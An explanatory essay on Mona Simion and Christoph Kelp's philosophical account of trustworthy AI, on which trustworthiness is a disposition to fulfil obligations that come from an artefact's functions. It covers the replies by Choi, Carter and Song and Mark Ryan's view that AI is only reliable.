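# Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence"

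## What problem does the paper address, and what does it mean by trustworthiness?

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) was written by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp at the University of Glasgow's Cogito Epistemology Research Centre. It appeared in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, which published commentaries on it by four other philosophers the same year. Simion and Kelp argue that an AI system can be trustworthy, not merely reliable. In their view, a trustworthy party is one with a strong enough disposition to fulfil its obligations. They developed this general theory for people before applying it to machines. They argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions.

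The policy interest in "trustworthy AI" comes from the worry that people will not use what they do not trust. If neither doctors nor patients trust a diagnostic system, they will probably ignore its recommendations, including the ones that would have helped. If the public does not trust self-driving cars, ordinary cars will stay on the road. Simion and Kelp share this worry and add that trust is only rational when the other party is trustworthy. Anyone who wants people to trust an AI system therefore first needs to know what would make it trustworthy.

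Policymakers and companies have mostly answered with lists. IBM, Microsoft and Ericsson have each published a framework, and a prominent public example is the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). An expert group drew it up after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, as a checklist with which developers can assess their own systems. It makes seven demands:

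- people must keep their agency and be able to oversee the system
- the system must be technically robust and safe
- it must protect privacy and handle data properly
- it must be transparent
- it must treat people fairly, without discrimination, and allow for their diversity
- it must be good for society and the environment
- someone must be accountable for it

Simion and Kelp have two complaints about such lists. One is that a list comes without an explanation. Even if a list sorted every AI system correctly into trustworthy and untrustworthy, it would still be unclear why it worked, and why (to use their example) explainability should be on it and transparency off it. Without an explanation, the list may only describe the familiar cases its compilers started from. An unfamiliar system could then meet every item without deserving trust, or deserve trust despite missing several. This is a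 fair point, though it matters less for a checklist than for a theory. A developer can benefit from the ALTAI list without knowing what unites its seven items. The lack of an explanation becomes a problem when two lists disagree, or when someone builds a system that the compilers never had in mind.

The other complaint is that the lists may describe only reliable AI rather than trustworthy AI. Technical robustness, for example, is also good in a bridge, and we can explain why without the idea of trust. Whether this complaint matters depends on how trust differs from reliance and whether that difference applies to machines. Some philosophers, including Mark Ryan, think it doesn't.

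### Reliance, trust and betrayal

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will do a certain thing, with no further attitude towards it. People rely on the temperature not to drop by twenty degrees in an afternoon, on a chair not to give way, and on the corner shop to be there tomorrow. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and they often try to identify that factor by looking at what happens when things go wrong. A friend who passes on a secret has betrayed the person who confided in them. When an alarm clock breaks, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, its owner may feel disappointed but has not been betrayed.

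The same behaviour can fall on either side of the line. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, which Simion wrote with J. Adam Carter, borrows a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague who is bad at judging quantities always brings too much lunch to work, and you eat the leftovers. If one day there are none, you go hungry and have no complaint. Now suppose that the two of you enjoy eating together, that your colleague has described tomorrow's lunch to you, and that you have said how much you look forward to it. If your colleague then turns up with nothing, you can reasonably expect an apology. (Hawley's explanation is that the colleague has made a commitment.)

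Feeling betrayed when someone lets us down is a useful but imperfect sign that we trusted them. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping this will make the teenager more responsible. This looks like trust, but if the car comes back dented, the parents will probably feel more disappointed than betrayed.

Trust is an attitude toward a party, whereas trustworthiness is a property of that party. Either can exist without the other. A con artist's victim trusts someone untrustworthy, and an honest person with an undeserved bad reputation may find no one willing to trust them. Simion and Kelp offer a theory of trustworthiness.

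### Goodwill and good character

Annette Baier gives an influential account of what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability. In her Tanner Lecture text *Trust*, trust includes a belief, usually unspoken, in the goodwill and competence of the person trusted. On this account, a reliable person does what they have committed to do, and a trustworthy person does it out of goodwill towards the person counting on them. This explains why someone who counted on another person's goodwill and met with indifference can feel betrayed, and not just wrong about what that person would do.

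The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with the goodwill account even when it is applied to human beings. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they bear us goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones, who once held a version of the view, gave it up because she found "goodwill" too narrow if it means friendly feeling, and unable to explain anything if it covers every decent motive.

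Nancy Potter locates the extra factor in character, so that a trustworthy person takes care of what others entrust to them because of the sort of person they are. She takes trustworthiness to be a virtue, a disposition to respond to other people's trust in the right way, given one's relationship to them and the other virtues one has or ought to have. This virtue cannot be a habit of honouring all trust, since people sometimes trust others to help them hide a murder, so the account depends heavily on what counts as the right way.

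Simion and Kelp focus on a different objection, that these accounts are too anthropocentric because goodwill and virtue belong to a human kind of psychology. We can ask whether a self-driving car or a factory robot is trustworthy, and the answer could still be yes or no if we learned that it has neither a will nor a character. They conclude that trustworthiness cannot consist in having a good will or a good character. In support, they cite Simon Blackburn's remark that people often trust quite happily while knowing little about the other party's psychology, supposing only that its traits are good enough for the task. They add that what holds for trust should hold for trustworthiness, since otherwise our trust in such cases would be misplaced, and it does not seem to be.

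Blackburn's remark gives Simion and Kelp little support. It shows that we can trust people without knowing their motives, but those motives could still affect whether the trust is well placed, just as ingredients affect whether food is safe even when we eat it without asking about them. The car example is a better argument, because a car presumably has no psychology. But a defender of the goodwill account can answer that "a trustworthy car" is just a loose way of saying "a reliable car". The objection therefore gives a reason to look for a less psychological account, but it does not refute the goodwill account for anyone who accepts that reading of "trustworthy car".

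### A disposition to fulfil obligations

The replacement comes from Kelp and Simion's *What is trustworthiness?* (2023), published in *Noûs*. They analyse claims like "Ann is trustworthy when it comes to keeping your secrets" and unqualified claims like "Ann is trustworthy". The first kind is about trustworthiness *to phi*, where "phi" stands for any particular kind of action. On their analysis, both kinds of claim are about dispositions to fulfil obligations.

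Simion and Kelp start by defining maximal trustworthiness. A party is maximally trustworthy to phi if and only if its disposition to fulfil its obligations to phi is as strong as a disposition can be. Hardly anyone meets this standard, and the closer a party comes to it, the more trustworthy it is to phi.

Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, define the strength of a disposition as the probability that it shows itself when its trigger, here the obligation, is present and conditions are suitable. For example, George generally washes the dishes when it is his turn, but he may fail to when the Eurovision final is on or when he is about to finish a book. Ann may also fail during Eurovision, but she will not let a book get in the way, so she is more trustworthy than George about the dishes. Failures under unsuitable conditions do not make someone less trustworthy.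 If Sally kept all ten of her lunch appointments and I missed one of my ten because the authorities suddenly put my neighbourhood into lockdown, Sally has the better record, but she is not more trustworthy than I am.

In ordinary speech we mostly call people trustworthy or not, without degrees. To account for this, Simion and Kelp add a threshold for counting as trustworthy, which varies with the conversational context. The threshold for being trustworthy at washing dishes is higher if Ann and George do it for a living in a restaurant than if they are somebody's teenage children.

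Trustworthiness on this account doesn't depend on motive. Someone who fulfils an obligation out of love and someone who does it out of habit can be equally trustworthy. This is why machines could be trustworthy too, provided that they can have obligations. The obligations don't have to be moral ones. Simion and Willard-Kyle allow that a professional thief can be perfectly trustworthy at fulfilling contracts to procure stolen goods. But a party that has no obligation to phi cannot be trustworthy to phi, except in a trivial sense.

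Being trustworthy full stop is more complicated, because it involves many kinds of action at once. Simion and Kelp give the threshold two dimensions, breadth (which actions count) and depth (how strong the disposition must be for each of them). Context settles breadth first, then depth. It may also allow several alternative sets of actions, since there is more than one way to be a trustworthy person. Let *d*(phi) be a party's degree of trustworthiness to phi, and *t*(phi) the degree that the context requires. The party counts as trustworthy if, for at least one relevant set of actions, *d*(phi) exceeds *t*(phi) for every phi in the set.

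Simion and Kelp call the use of "trustworthy" in "George is a trustworthy babysitter" attributive, because the noun supplies a domain. The relevant actions are those that belong to babysitting, such as watching the children and feeding them, though the speakers' interests can change which actions count. Suppose the speakers are the children's parents, who require 0.95 for watching and 0.8 for feeding. If George scores 0.9 on watching and 0.99 on feeding, the sentence is false, because he has to pass on every action in the set and his high score on feeding does not make up for the shortfall on watching.

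"George is trustworthy" is a predicative use. No noun supplies a domain, so the speakers' practical interests alone determine which actions are relevant. When two parents are choosing a sitter, the sentence may mean much the same as the attributive "George is a trustworthy babysitter." If two friends are wondering whether to tell George about a divorce, it will have more to do with keeping secrets, and George could be an excellent babysitter without being trustworthy in this sense.

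This fits the way people talk, but it is awkward for the policy debate that prompted the paper. Simion and Kelp say that "Ann is a trustworthy physician" may refer to different actions for Ann's patients and for the hospital's stakeholders. The same must be true of a diagnostic AI system. The label "trustworthy AI" would then have no fixed meaning until someone specified the tasks, the standard and the people whose interests set them.

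### Doing more than one's duty

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, one of the four commentaries, Dong-yong Choi objects that trustworthiness does not depend only on obligations. Choi imagines two devices with equally strong dispositions to navigate vehicles. Only device A is obligated to navigate them, but device B does so anyway. Choi finds B at least as trustworthy as A to navigate, and in fact more so, because B's navigating is supererogatory, meaning that it is good but goes beyond duty. On the obligation account, B gets no credit for navigating, and the question of whether it is trustworthy to navigate does not arise.

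Choi expects an answer that draws on the *Noûs* paper, in which Kelp and Simion discuss Ann, who buys her coffee at the local shop every morning. If she stays away one day, the owner may be disappointed but has no right to feel betrayed, because Ann had no obligation to come. Likewise, nobody has a right to feel betrayed when another person declines to do something supererogatory, so supererogation would seem to have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

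Choi replies that betrayal is a bad test. Perhaps the rich have an obligation to give to the poor simply because it is right, and not because the poor have a claim on their money. If so, a poor person whom the rich ignore could not properly feel betrayed, yet the rich would have failed in an obligation, which bears on trustworthiness on Kelp and Simion's own account. The example is evidence against the test, but it does not show that supererogation bears on trustworthiness. Choi's only support for that claim is the intuition about the two devices.

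In *Trustworthy AI*, their response to the commentaries, Kelp and Simion (2024) restate Choi's case before answering it. They compare two parties who are alike except that one has a disposition to go beyond duty. This differs slightly from Choi's example, in which the devices do the same thing but have different obligations.

Kelp and Simion mainly answer that most theories of supererogation leave an obligation in place. Anti-supererogationists hold that morally good acts are always obligatory. Qualified supererogationists accept that people can in a sense go beyond duty, but hold that a weaker obligation remains, one that it makes no sense to enforce or that people have an excuse or permission not to fulfil. Under either theory, the party who does the extra thing has a stronger disposition to fulfil obligations and so is more trustworthy, as Choi wants. Only unqualified supererogationism,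 which places such acts entirely outside duty, could undermine this answer. Kelp and Simion reject that view because they want to keep the principle that we ought to promote value, and they point out that the majority agrees with them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), David Heyd does say that the qualified view is probably the most common, but he also thinks that no argument for any of the three views is decisive, so being in the majority gives Kelp and Simion little support.

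Kelp and Simion then argue that even genuine supererogation would not undermine their account. They compare two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. It is fine to prefer that nursery, they say, but it is not more trustworthy. If the difference is instead more fruit for dessert, the nursery that serves more may well seem more trustworthy. But they reply that nurseries are subject to moral and social norms as well as laws, and those norms include feeding children healthily, so the extra fruit was part of the nursery's duty all along. If the nursery serves too much fruit, it tends to stop seeming more trustworthy.

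The fruit is a good example, and it probably explains many cases in which doing more seems to make people more trustworthy. The stickers are harder to reconcile with the main answer. If we ought to promote value, and stickers add a little value, then the nursery that hands them out fulfills a small obligation that the other one neglects. It should therefore be slightly more trustworthy, but Kelp and Simion's own intuition is that it is not.

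Device B raises a bigger problem. A nursery can have moral duties because people run it. But elsewhere in the same response, Kelp and Simion doubt that artefacts come under moral norms just because they take part in social practices or do jobs humans used to do. If they are right, it is hard to see where B would get even a weak obligation to navigate, so the main answer works at best for people.

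Simion and Kelp could still treat B as they treat Ann and her coffee, and say that B is a reliable navigator whose trustworthiness is not at issue. This reply is consistent, and it somewhat weakens Choi's stronger claim. We admire people who do more than they have to because it shows generosity, and a device that navigates without an obligation is not being generous. But the weaker claim, that B is at least as trustworthy as A, still stands. A driver choosing between the two has no reason to prefer A, because the driver would be equally lost if either failed, even though A would have malfunctioned and B would only have stopped doing something useful.

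How often such a case could arise is a separate question. Choi's example is a future AI system with general intelligence that picks up a new and beneficial function from its surroundings, one that its designers did not intend and that no history of success has established. On Simion and Kelp's theory of functions, that history can develop later. If the new function keeps benefiting people, and this helps explain why systems of that type continue to exist, the system acquires an obligation.

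## How can an AI have obligations, and what must it do to be trustworthy?

Hearts, knives and washing machines can all work badly, and if a thing is working badly there must be some other way that it should be working. Simion and Kelp build their case on this familiar kind of "should". The argument has five steps:

1. If something has a function, there are facts about what it should do and how it should work.
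2. Artefacts, meaning things that people make for a purpose, have functions.
3. AI systems are artefacts.
4. So there are things that an AI system should do, and these are its obligations.
5. An AI system can have a stronger or weaker disposition to do them, and the stronger it is, the more trustworthy the system.

Steps 2 and 3 are hardly controversial, and step 5 applies the general account of trustworthiness. The difficult part is getting from the "should" in step 1 to the obligations in step 4. One might object that only a being with a human-like mind can have obligations, which would make Simion and Kelp's account as anthropocentric as the ones they reject. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, another of the four commentaries, finds this objection uncharitable. Many human obligations, such as those we take on by making agreements, depend on our psychology, but the argument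 only needs obligations that come from functions. Anyone who denies that AI systems have those must deny either that the systems have functions or that functions generate norms, and Carter thinks either denial would need a lot of explanation.

### Two ways to get a function

A heart has an *etiological* function, which comes from a history of success. Our ancestors' hearts benefited them by pumping blood, which is part of why hearts still exist. Kelp and Simion distinguish between normal functioning (the heart beats at a certain rate), normal conditions (arteries and veins connect to it in the right way) and fulfilment of the function (it pumps blood). A heart should beat at the right rate, and when it does so under normal conditions, it should pump blood. A donor heart in a cool box doesn't pump blood, but it isn't malfunctioning, because it isn't under normal conditions.

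Practices can have etiological functions too. Simion and Kelp think people still tell each other things partly because hearers have gained knowledge this way and benefited from it. Someone who tells others something without knowing it is true is therefore doing it badly, much as a heart with the wrong rhythm beats badly.

Artefacts start out with a *design* function, which comes from the designer's intentions, so even failed inventions have one. Many artefacts also acquire an etiological function. A knife has the design function of cutting because its designer meant it to cut. Cutting is also its etiological function, because earlier knives cut, which benefited their users and helps explain why knives still exist.

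Each function has its own standard for functioning properly. A knife meets the design standard if it works in the way its designer intended, and the etiological standard if it works in a way that reliably leads to cutting in normal conditions. Most knives that meet one standard also meet the other. But if the designer chose a way of working that doesn't reliably lead to cutting, a knife that works as intended meets only the design standard.

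### A diagnostic AI that misses simple tumours

Simion and Kelp describe a cancer-diagnosis AI that works as designed but cannot recognise the simplest, most ordinary tumours, because its design leaves this ability out. In a worse version, the design includes a line that makes the system crash whenever it encounters such a tumour. Neither version seems as trustworthy as a normal diagnostic AI, and a theory of trustworthy AI should explain why.

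The rival theory that comes closest to doing so is the commitment account, which Katherine Hawley defends in *How to be trustworthy* (2019). In the chapter *Trustworthiness*, she describes being trustworthy as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. This requires caution about new commitments and diligence about existing ones, but no particular motive. A commitment is not a state of mind either. In an example from Lewendon-Evans's 2020 review of the book, someone who accepts a party invitation and then can't be bothered to go is still committed to going. Many commitments are unspoken and arise from conventions and mutual expectations.

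An AI doesn't literally commit to anything. But Simion and Kelp suggest that a defender of the account could say it has commitments through its design, so that a diagnostic AI is "committed" to working as its designers intended. Some computer scientists have made similar proposals. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) describes a proposal by Jacovi and colleagues, with roots in Hawley's work, that a trustworthy AI fulfils explicit "contracts". Designers typically specify these contracts, which might include keeping accuracy above 90%.

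The faulty AI is a counterexample to the design version. It fulfils every commitment in its design, so the design version implies that it is as trustworthy as a normal diagnostic AI. Appealing to contracts has the same problem if no contract the designers write covers simple tumours.

Hawley addresses the problem of commitments that a person should have taken on but didn't by arguing that we take on meta-commitments when we enter a friendship or start a job. These are commitments to incur further commitments later. A cancer-diagnosis AI might likewise have a meta-commitment, just by being that kind of AI, to have a design that covers simple tumours. Simion and Kelp reply that this meta-commitment has no source. If an AI's commitments come from its design, then those it has as a member of a kind would have to come from the design of the kind. There is no design plan for cancer-diagnosis AI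 in general, only for particular products.

This reply works only if design is the sole source of an AI's commitments, and a defender of the commitment account could drop that assumption. A hospital that buys a cancer-diagnosis AI expects it to find common tumours, and the seller knows this. If conventions and mutual expectations can create commitments between people, they can create one here. But that commitment would more naturally belong to the seller than to the machine, so the account would then describe the company's trustworthiness rather than the AI's.

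Simion and Kelp also object that, on the commitment account, one can be trustworthy by having no commitments. A self-driving car might, perhaps by design, take on no commitments, not even to drive you to City Hall when you tell it to. It would never leave a commitment unfulfilled, yet it doesn't seem trustworthy. At the very least, they say, it is less trustworthy than a car that takes on such commitments and sometimes fails to fulfill them.

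Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, discussed people who behave like this, always hedging and never taking on responsibilities. Hawley considers this a vice, but one opposed to untrustworthiness. We could similarly call the car useless without calling it untrustworthy, and I doubt that intuition alone can decide between the two descriptions. The function account at least gives a reason to call the car untrustworthy. If self-driving cars continue to exist because they take people where they want to go, a car that never does so fails to meet its obligations.

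### Degrees, thresholds and the override rule

Simion and Kelp extend their general definition of maximal trustworthiness to AI by basing an AI system's obligations on its functions. An AI system is maximally trustworthy to phi if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet the obligations to phi that come from its functional norms. These norms can come from its design function, its etiological function or both. If they conflict, etiological norms override design norms.

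The faulty AI correctly counts as malfunctioning on the etiological account. Cancer-diagnosis AIs continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that can't recognise simple tumours fails to fulfil its etiological function, even if it follows its design faithfully.

Some invented detection rates show how degrees and thresholds work. In this example, all the scans are of normal quality and the three systems raise equally few false alarms.

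| System | Simple tumours found | Difficult tumours found |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3% | 92% |
| Normal | 97% | 90% |
| Mediocre | 92% | 88% |

Suppose a hospital wants a system that can work without a radiologist, and requires scores of 95% on simple tumours and 85% on difficult ones. Only the normal system is trustworthy by that standard. If a radiologist also reads every scan, the hospital may accept 90% and 80%, and the mediocre system passes too. The faulty system fails both standards, despite its high score on difficult tumours. Without the override rule, it would do very well, because its design doesn't require it to find simple tumours, so its 3% score on them would not count against it.

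Detection rates are only a rough measure of the disposition, however, because it also matters how the system gets its results. Kelp and Simion say that a trustworthy AI does its job in the way its design or selection history prescribes. A system that found tumours only by detecting a stamp that one hospital puts on its cancer patients' scans would have an excellent detection rate there, but it would not be working as it should.

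Simion and Kelp argue that an artefact's history should override its design because what matters most for a thing with a function is that it fulfils that function reliably. Etiological proper functioning ensures this, while design-based proper functioning may not. They add that when people discover a more reliable way for an artefact to do its job, later designs tend to adopt it. This second argument describes what manufacturers do, and it doesn't show that the etiological norm has authority over a machine already in use. The first argument is better, and it doesn't count against innovation, because the etiological standard for knives requires a way of working that reliably leads to cutting, and a new kind of blade can meet that standard.

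The rule also has some support from outside the debate about trust. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton argues that the usual view, on which an artefact's function depends on its maker's intentions, is "fatally flawed", and proposes an etiological view instead. Simion and Kelp don't need a claim this strong, since they keep design functions and only rank them lower. Others, such as Karen Neander, disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she thinks that an artefact has a function as soon as a designer selects it for some effect, believing or hoping that it will have that effect.

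### Systems without a history, and the choice of type

The override rule applies only to things with a history, and new inventions have none. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga requires theories of function to allow that the first object of a new kind can have a function. Gideon Sundback's first zipper, for example, already had the function of binding the edges of two pieces of clothing. Purely etiological theories can't explain this, but Simion and Kelp can, because they also recognise design functions.

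Simion and Kelp don't discuss what then happens to the override rule. Suppose the faulty AI had been the first cancer-diagnosis AI ever built. Only its design would give it obligations, and it would meet all of them, so it would be highly trustworthy, although it would miss the same tumours and endanger the same patients as before. If better systems later came into wide use and gave the type a history, it could become untrustworthy without having changed.

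We can solve part of the problem by separating what the designers wanted from the plan they drew up. If they wanted to detect cancer but forgot about simple tumours, the system falls short of their aim. Ruth Millikan's theory of functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, allows for such cases. On that theory, intentions have the function of producing things that serve a purpose, and the products derive their functions from those intentions. So even a new type of can opener that doesn't work has the function of opening cans. But the distinction between aim and plan doesn't help with the AI that crashes by design, if its designers wanted it to crash.

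We could instead say that the first diagnostic AI belonged to an older and broader type with plenty of history, such as medical tests. Simion and Kelp leave open who decides which type a system belongs to. Ferrario raises a related question while trying to work out when two AI systems count as the same. Ferrario classifies systems by their technical function, such as predicting a certain output from certain data. We can always describe a function in more detail, and each added detail picks out a narrower kind within the last. How much detail to use depends on our theoretical or practical purposes.

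How the override rule applies depends a lot on how we classify the system. The faulty system is a bad cancer-diagnosis AI, but it may be an excellent detector of difficult tumours. If hospitals have long bought such detectors to use alongside ordinary ones, missing simple tumours might not violate any norm.

Simion and Kelp could appeal to context here, since they use the attributive phrase "qua diagnostic AI" when they call the normal system more trustworthy. But context only determines which obligations the speakers are asking about. If it also determined which obligations the system has, a manufacturer could escape an obligation by renaming the product. The override rule fits better with looking at what people have used similar systems for and which benefits have kept those systems in existence. This may still leave several types to choose from, but the manufacturer couldn't simply pick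 one.

### Where the lists come from

Simion and Kelp complain that official lists of trustworthy-AI properties don't explain why those properties belong on them. Their function account also supplies this explanation. On this account, a property belongs on the list for a given type of AI if having it is part of being disposed to fulfil the obligations that come from that type's functions. For instance, AI systems should be safe, just and human-centred insofar as this amounts to functioning in the way that explains why they continue to exist. Choi rejects the account but considers this unifying explanation a strong reason in its favour.

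It follows that different types of AI need different lists. If a type of diagnostic AI has survived because patients do better when doctors use it, safety is on its list, because an unsafe system would not bring that benefit. Simion and Kelp argue that a system that scores people's creditworthiness plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their score. But a diagnostic AI can be trustworthy even if patients get little explanation of how it works. The function of explanation is to generate understanding, and they say laypeople can gain little or none in complicated medical diagnostics, however much one explains.

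The contrast is plausible, but the credit example is incomplete. Applicants' need for explanations shows only that explanations would be good for them. To establish an etiological obligation, Simion and Kelp would have to show that credit-scoring systems continue to exist partly because they provide explanations, and they offer no evidence of this. Lenders might keep using such a system because it predicts who will repay, whether or not it explains anything. A designer could still make explanation part of the system's design function, but then the obligation would depend on the designer's choice.

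The medical example concerns only patients. Doctors can understand much more, so a diagnostic AI could still owe them explanations. Patients may also be able to understand part of a diagnosis, such as which area of a scan looks suspicious, even if they can't understand the system's inner workings.

The word "insofar" in the claim about safety and justice also matters, because if a type of AI thrives without being safe or just, its history gives it no obligation to be either. This is a problem for the account when harmful systems work as intended.

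### Does a function create an obligation?

Choi objects to the step from functions to obligations itself. Suppose a bioengineer creates a human being and designs this person's mind so that she will dedicate her whole life to navigating vehicles. Her skill at navigating has also kept her alive. Choi thinks this person has no obligation to navigate. The AI in a GPS device is similar, since people programmed it to navigate and it continues to exist because it does. So it seems to have no obligation to navigate either.

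Choi considers several ways for Simion and Kelp to defend the step. They could say that the GPS has a positive attitude towards navigating well, so failing to navigate would be incoherent. But that would only make navigating rational, not obligatory. They could borrow Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, and add that the GPS survives by navigating. But the source of this duty is unclear. If it comes from a duty to benefit people, which the AI has because its designers programmed it to benefit people, the argument is circular. If it comes from the value of the AI itself, then an AI that would survive without doing its job has no obligation to do it. Finally, they could borrow from virtue ethics and say that a GPS lives well by exercising its core capacity, but Simion and Kelp reject accounts that rely on virtues.

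Kelp and Simion reply that Choi has misdescribed the obligation, because a thing with a function ought to fulfil it only when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. A GPS that nobody ever installs in a car never guides anyone, but it violates no obligation, because it is not in normal conditions. A GPS in a car that nobody drives is in normal conditions but is not functioning, so it violates no obligation either.

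This clarifies what the obligation is, but it doesn't directly address the engineered human. We can imagine her in a moving car, awake and healthy, with a driver who needs directions. The conditions are now as normal as they could be, and it still seems permissible for her to refuse to navigate if she would rather do something else.

Simion and Kelp could point out that she is only one person. An etiological function normally requires earlier members of a type whose success helps explain why the type still exists, and she has no such predecessors. But Choi could change the example to include generations of engineered navigators, each of whom exists because the previous one navigated well. It seems no more plausible that the latest of them is obligated to navigate than that she is.

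A better reply would build on Carter's point that obligations from functions are a distinct kind of obligation. A heart should pump blood, but nobody thinks this is a moral duty. In the same sense, the engineered human should navigate, and if she doesn't, she fails by the standard that her makers and her history have set. Unlike a GPS, she can ignore that standard because she is a person with a life of her own. This answers the counterexample, but it also means that an AI's obligations are only standards of correct working, like those for hearts and washing machines. It is then less clear that a "trustworthy" AI is anything more than one that reliably works as it should.

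## Is AI only reliable, as sceptics say?

The philosopher Mark Ryan thinks that even the best AI system is only reliable, not trustworthy. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) responds to the European Commission's expert group, which wanted people to be able to trust the AI technology itself, the designers and organisations behind it, and the social and technical systems around it. Ryan accepts trusting the people and organisations but objects to trusting the technology, and recommends that AI ethicists replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

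Ryan's argument is about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks. He sets aside general AI, which would have abilities as broad as a human's, as still speculative. Many systems now do far more kinds of tasks than those of 2020, but this alone doesn't undermine the argument, which depends on AI's lack of feelings and moral responsibility.

### Five components of trust

On Ryan's definition, if A trusts B to do something, then A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what B does. A may also have a view about B's motive and feel betrayed if B fails. These components come in degrees, and some can be present without others. A friend who promises to climb Everest with you may be sincere but lack the physical competence. You can then hope that he will do it, but you can hardly trust him to.

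AI can meet the first three conditions. People may lack confidence in it now, but they once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Competence is mostly an engineering problem, and anyone riding in a self-driving car is vulnerable to what the car does.

Ryan thinks AI falls short because it cannot betray anyone. A computer that won't start or a dog that tears up the couch can only disappoint its owner, as a broken alarm clock does. Ryan also discusses Herman Tavani's imagined case of owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no alternative. Ryan agrees, and holds that only full moral agents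 can betray anyone.

How much the last two components matter depends on which of three accounts of trust we accept. On the rational account, trusting someone is just predicting that they will do what we want. The affective account is the same as the goodwill account. On the normative account, we expect the other party to do what it ought to do because it is committed to its relationship with us.

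| Component | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Competence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| Motive | Any or none | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | Only on the rational account |

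AI therefore meets every condition of the rational account. Ryan responds that this account describes reliance, not trust. In an example from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict that he will treat them well, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which Ryan thinks is wrong. Ryan also points out, following Onora O'Neill, that trust can go beyond the evidence of past behaviour, as when people sign a peace treaty with those who broke their trust before.

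The employer is an awkward case for Simion and Kelp too, because motives don't matter on their account either. If he has a strong disposition to fulfil his obligations to his staff, he is trustworthy in that respect. Their best answer is probably that his disposition is weaker than it looks. If he behaves well only for fear of being caught, he will behave badly when he expects to get away with it, and he will often have the chance at work. But if he could never escape sanctions, Simion and Kelp would have to call him trustworthy.

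On the affective account, the trustee must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Programmers can make an AI imitate an emotional reaction, but Ryan thinks nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. On the normative account, the trustee must understand what others expect of it and be free to decide whether to do it. For example, if a friend asks you to keep a secret and you learn that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, you should break his trust. The trustee must also be "an appropriate subject of blame" when it lets someone down.

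Ryan argues that AI can't be blamed, but most of his argument supports blaming people. Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disown a crash that its software caused. That is a good reason to hold carmakers responsible, but it doesn't show that the AI is blameless, since two parties can share the blame. Still, few people would want to blame a program that reads scans, and Simion and Kelp don't suggest doing so.

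Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, encourages people to treat AI as if it were human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. The last of these harms is the most serious, because a company has an interest in having its customers blame the machine.

### Can an AI betray us?

Simion and Kelp mention Ryan only in a footnote, where they say that Ryan, unlike them, thinks no proper account of trust or trustworthiness applies to AI. They don't explain why Ryan is wrong. They ask what would make an AI trustworthy, and largely take for granted that an AI can be. Carter acknowledges this assumption in a footnote, where he says that someone who thinks trust is essentially human could simply talk about "reliable" AI instead. He accepts the assumption for the sake of discussion.

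We therefore have to piece together their answer to Ryan from the paper and their later reply to Fei Song, who wrote another of the four commentaries. In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Song defends the goodwill account, on which trustworthiness requires goodwill. As Kelp and Simion summarise her case, she points out that it is controversial whether trustworthy AI exists, and that the goodwill account at least allows for it in future, if AI acquires the right kind of agency and a good will. She also objects that the obligation account has the unwelcome consequence that an AI can betray us, because trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed.

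Kelp and Simion argue that people deny that AI can be trustworthy because they accept views like the goodwill account, so this denial is not independent evidence for those views.

Simion and Kelp reconstruct Song's objection about betrayal as a chain of inferences. If an AI is trustworthy, it is permissible to trust it. If it is permissible to trust it, it is possible to trust it, and if it is possible to trust it, it can betray us. Simion and Kelp reject the first step. Suppose a joker plants misleading evidence that a trustworthy person is a crook. Nobody who sees the evidence should trust this person, even though the person is trustworthy. The example works, but it doesn't weaken Song's objection much. Someone who knew about the joke could properly trust the victim, and Song only needs the claim that it is possible for somebody to trust a trustworthy AI.

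Their main answer is that perhaps an AI *can* betray us. They return to Hawley's colleague with the extra lunches. After enough lunches, you can expect sandwiches in the predictive sense but not the normative sense, because your colleague has no duty to bring them. Simion and Kelp suggest that this is the difference between reliance and trust. An AI's functions generate norms, so we can have normative expectations of it. A patient is entitled to think that a cancer-diagnosis AI *should* find a simple tumour, not just that it probably will. If betrayal means failing to meet a normative expectation, an AI can betray the patient.

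Ryan uses the same distinction between predictive and normative expectations to introduce the normative account of trust. Ryan also thinks the trustee must be someone we can blame, whereas Simion and Kelp require only that a norm applies to the trustee. A lift meets their requirement because it should respond when you press the button, but not Ryan's, because it makes no sense to blame a lift for getting stuck.

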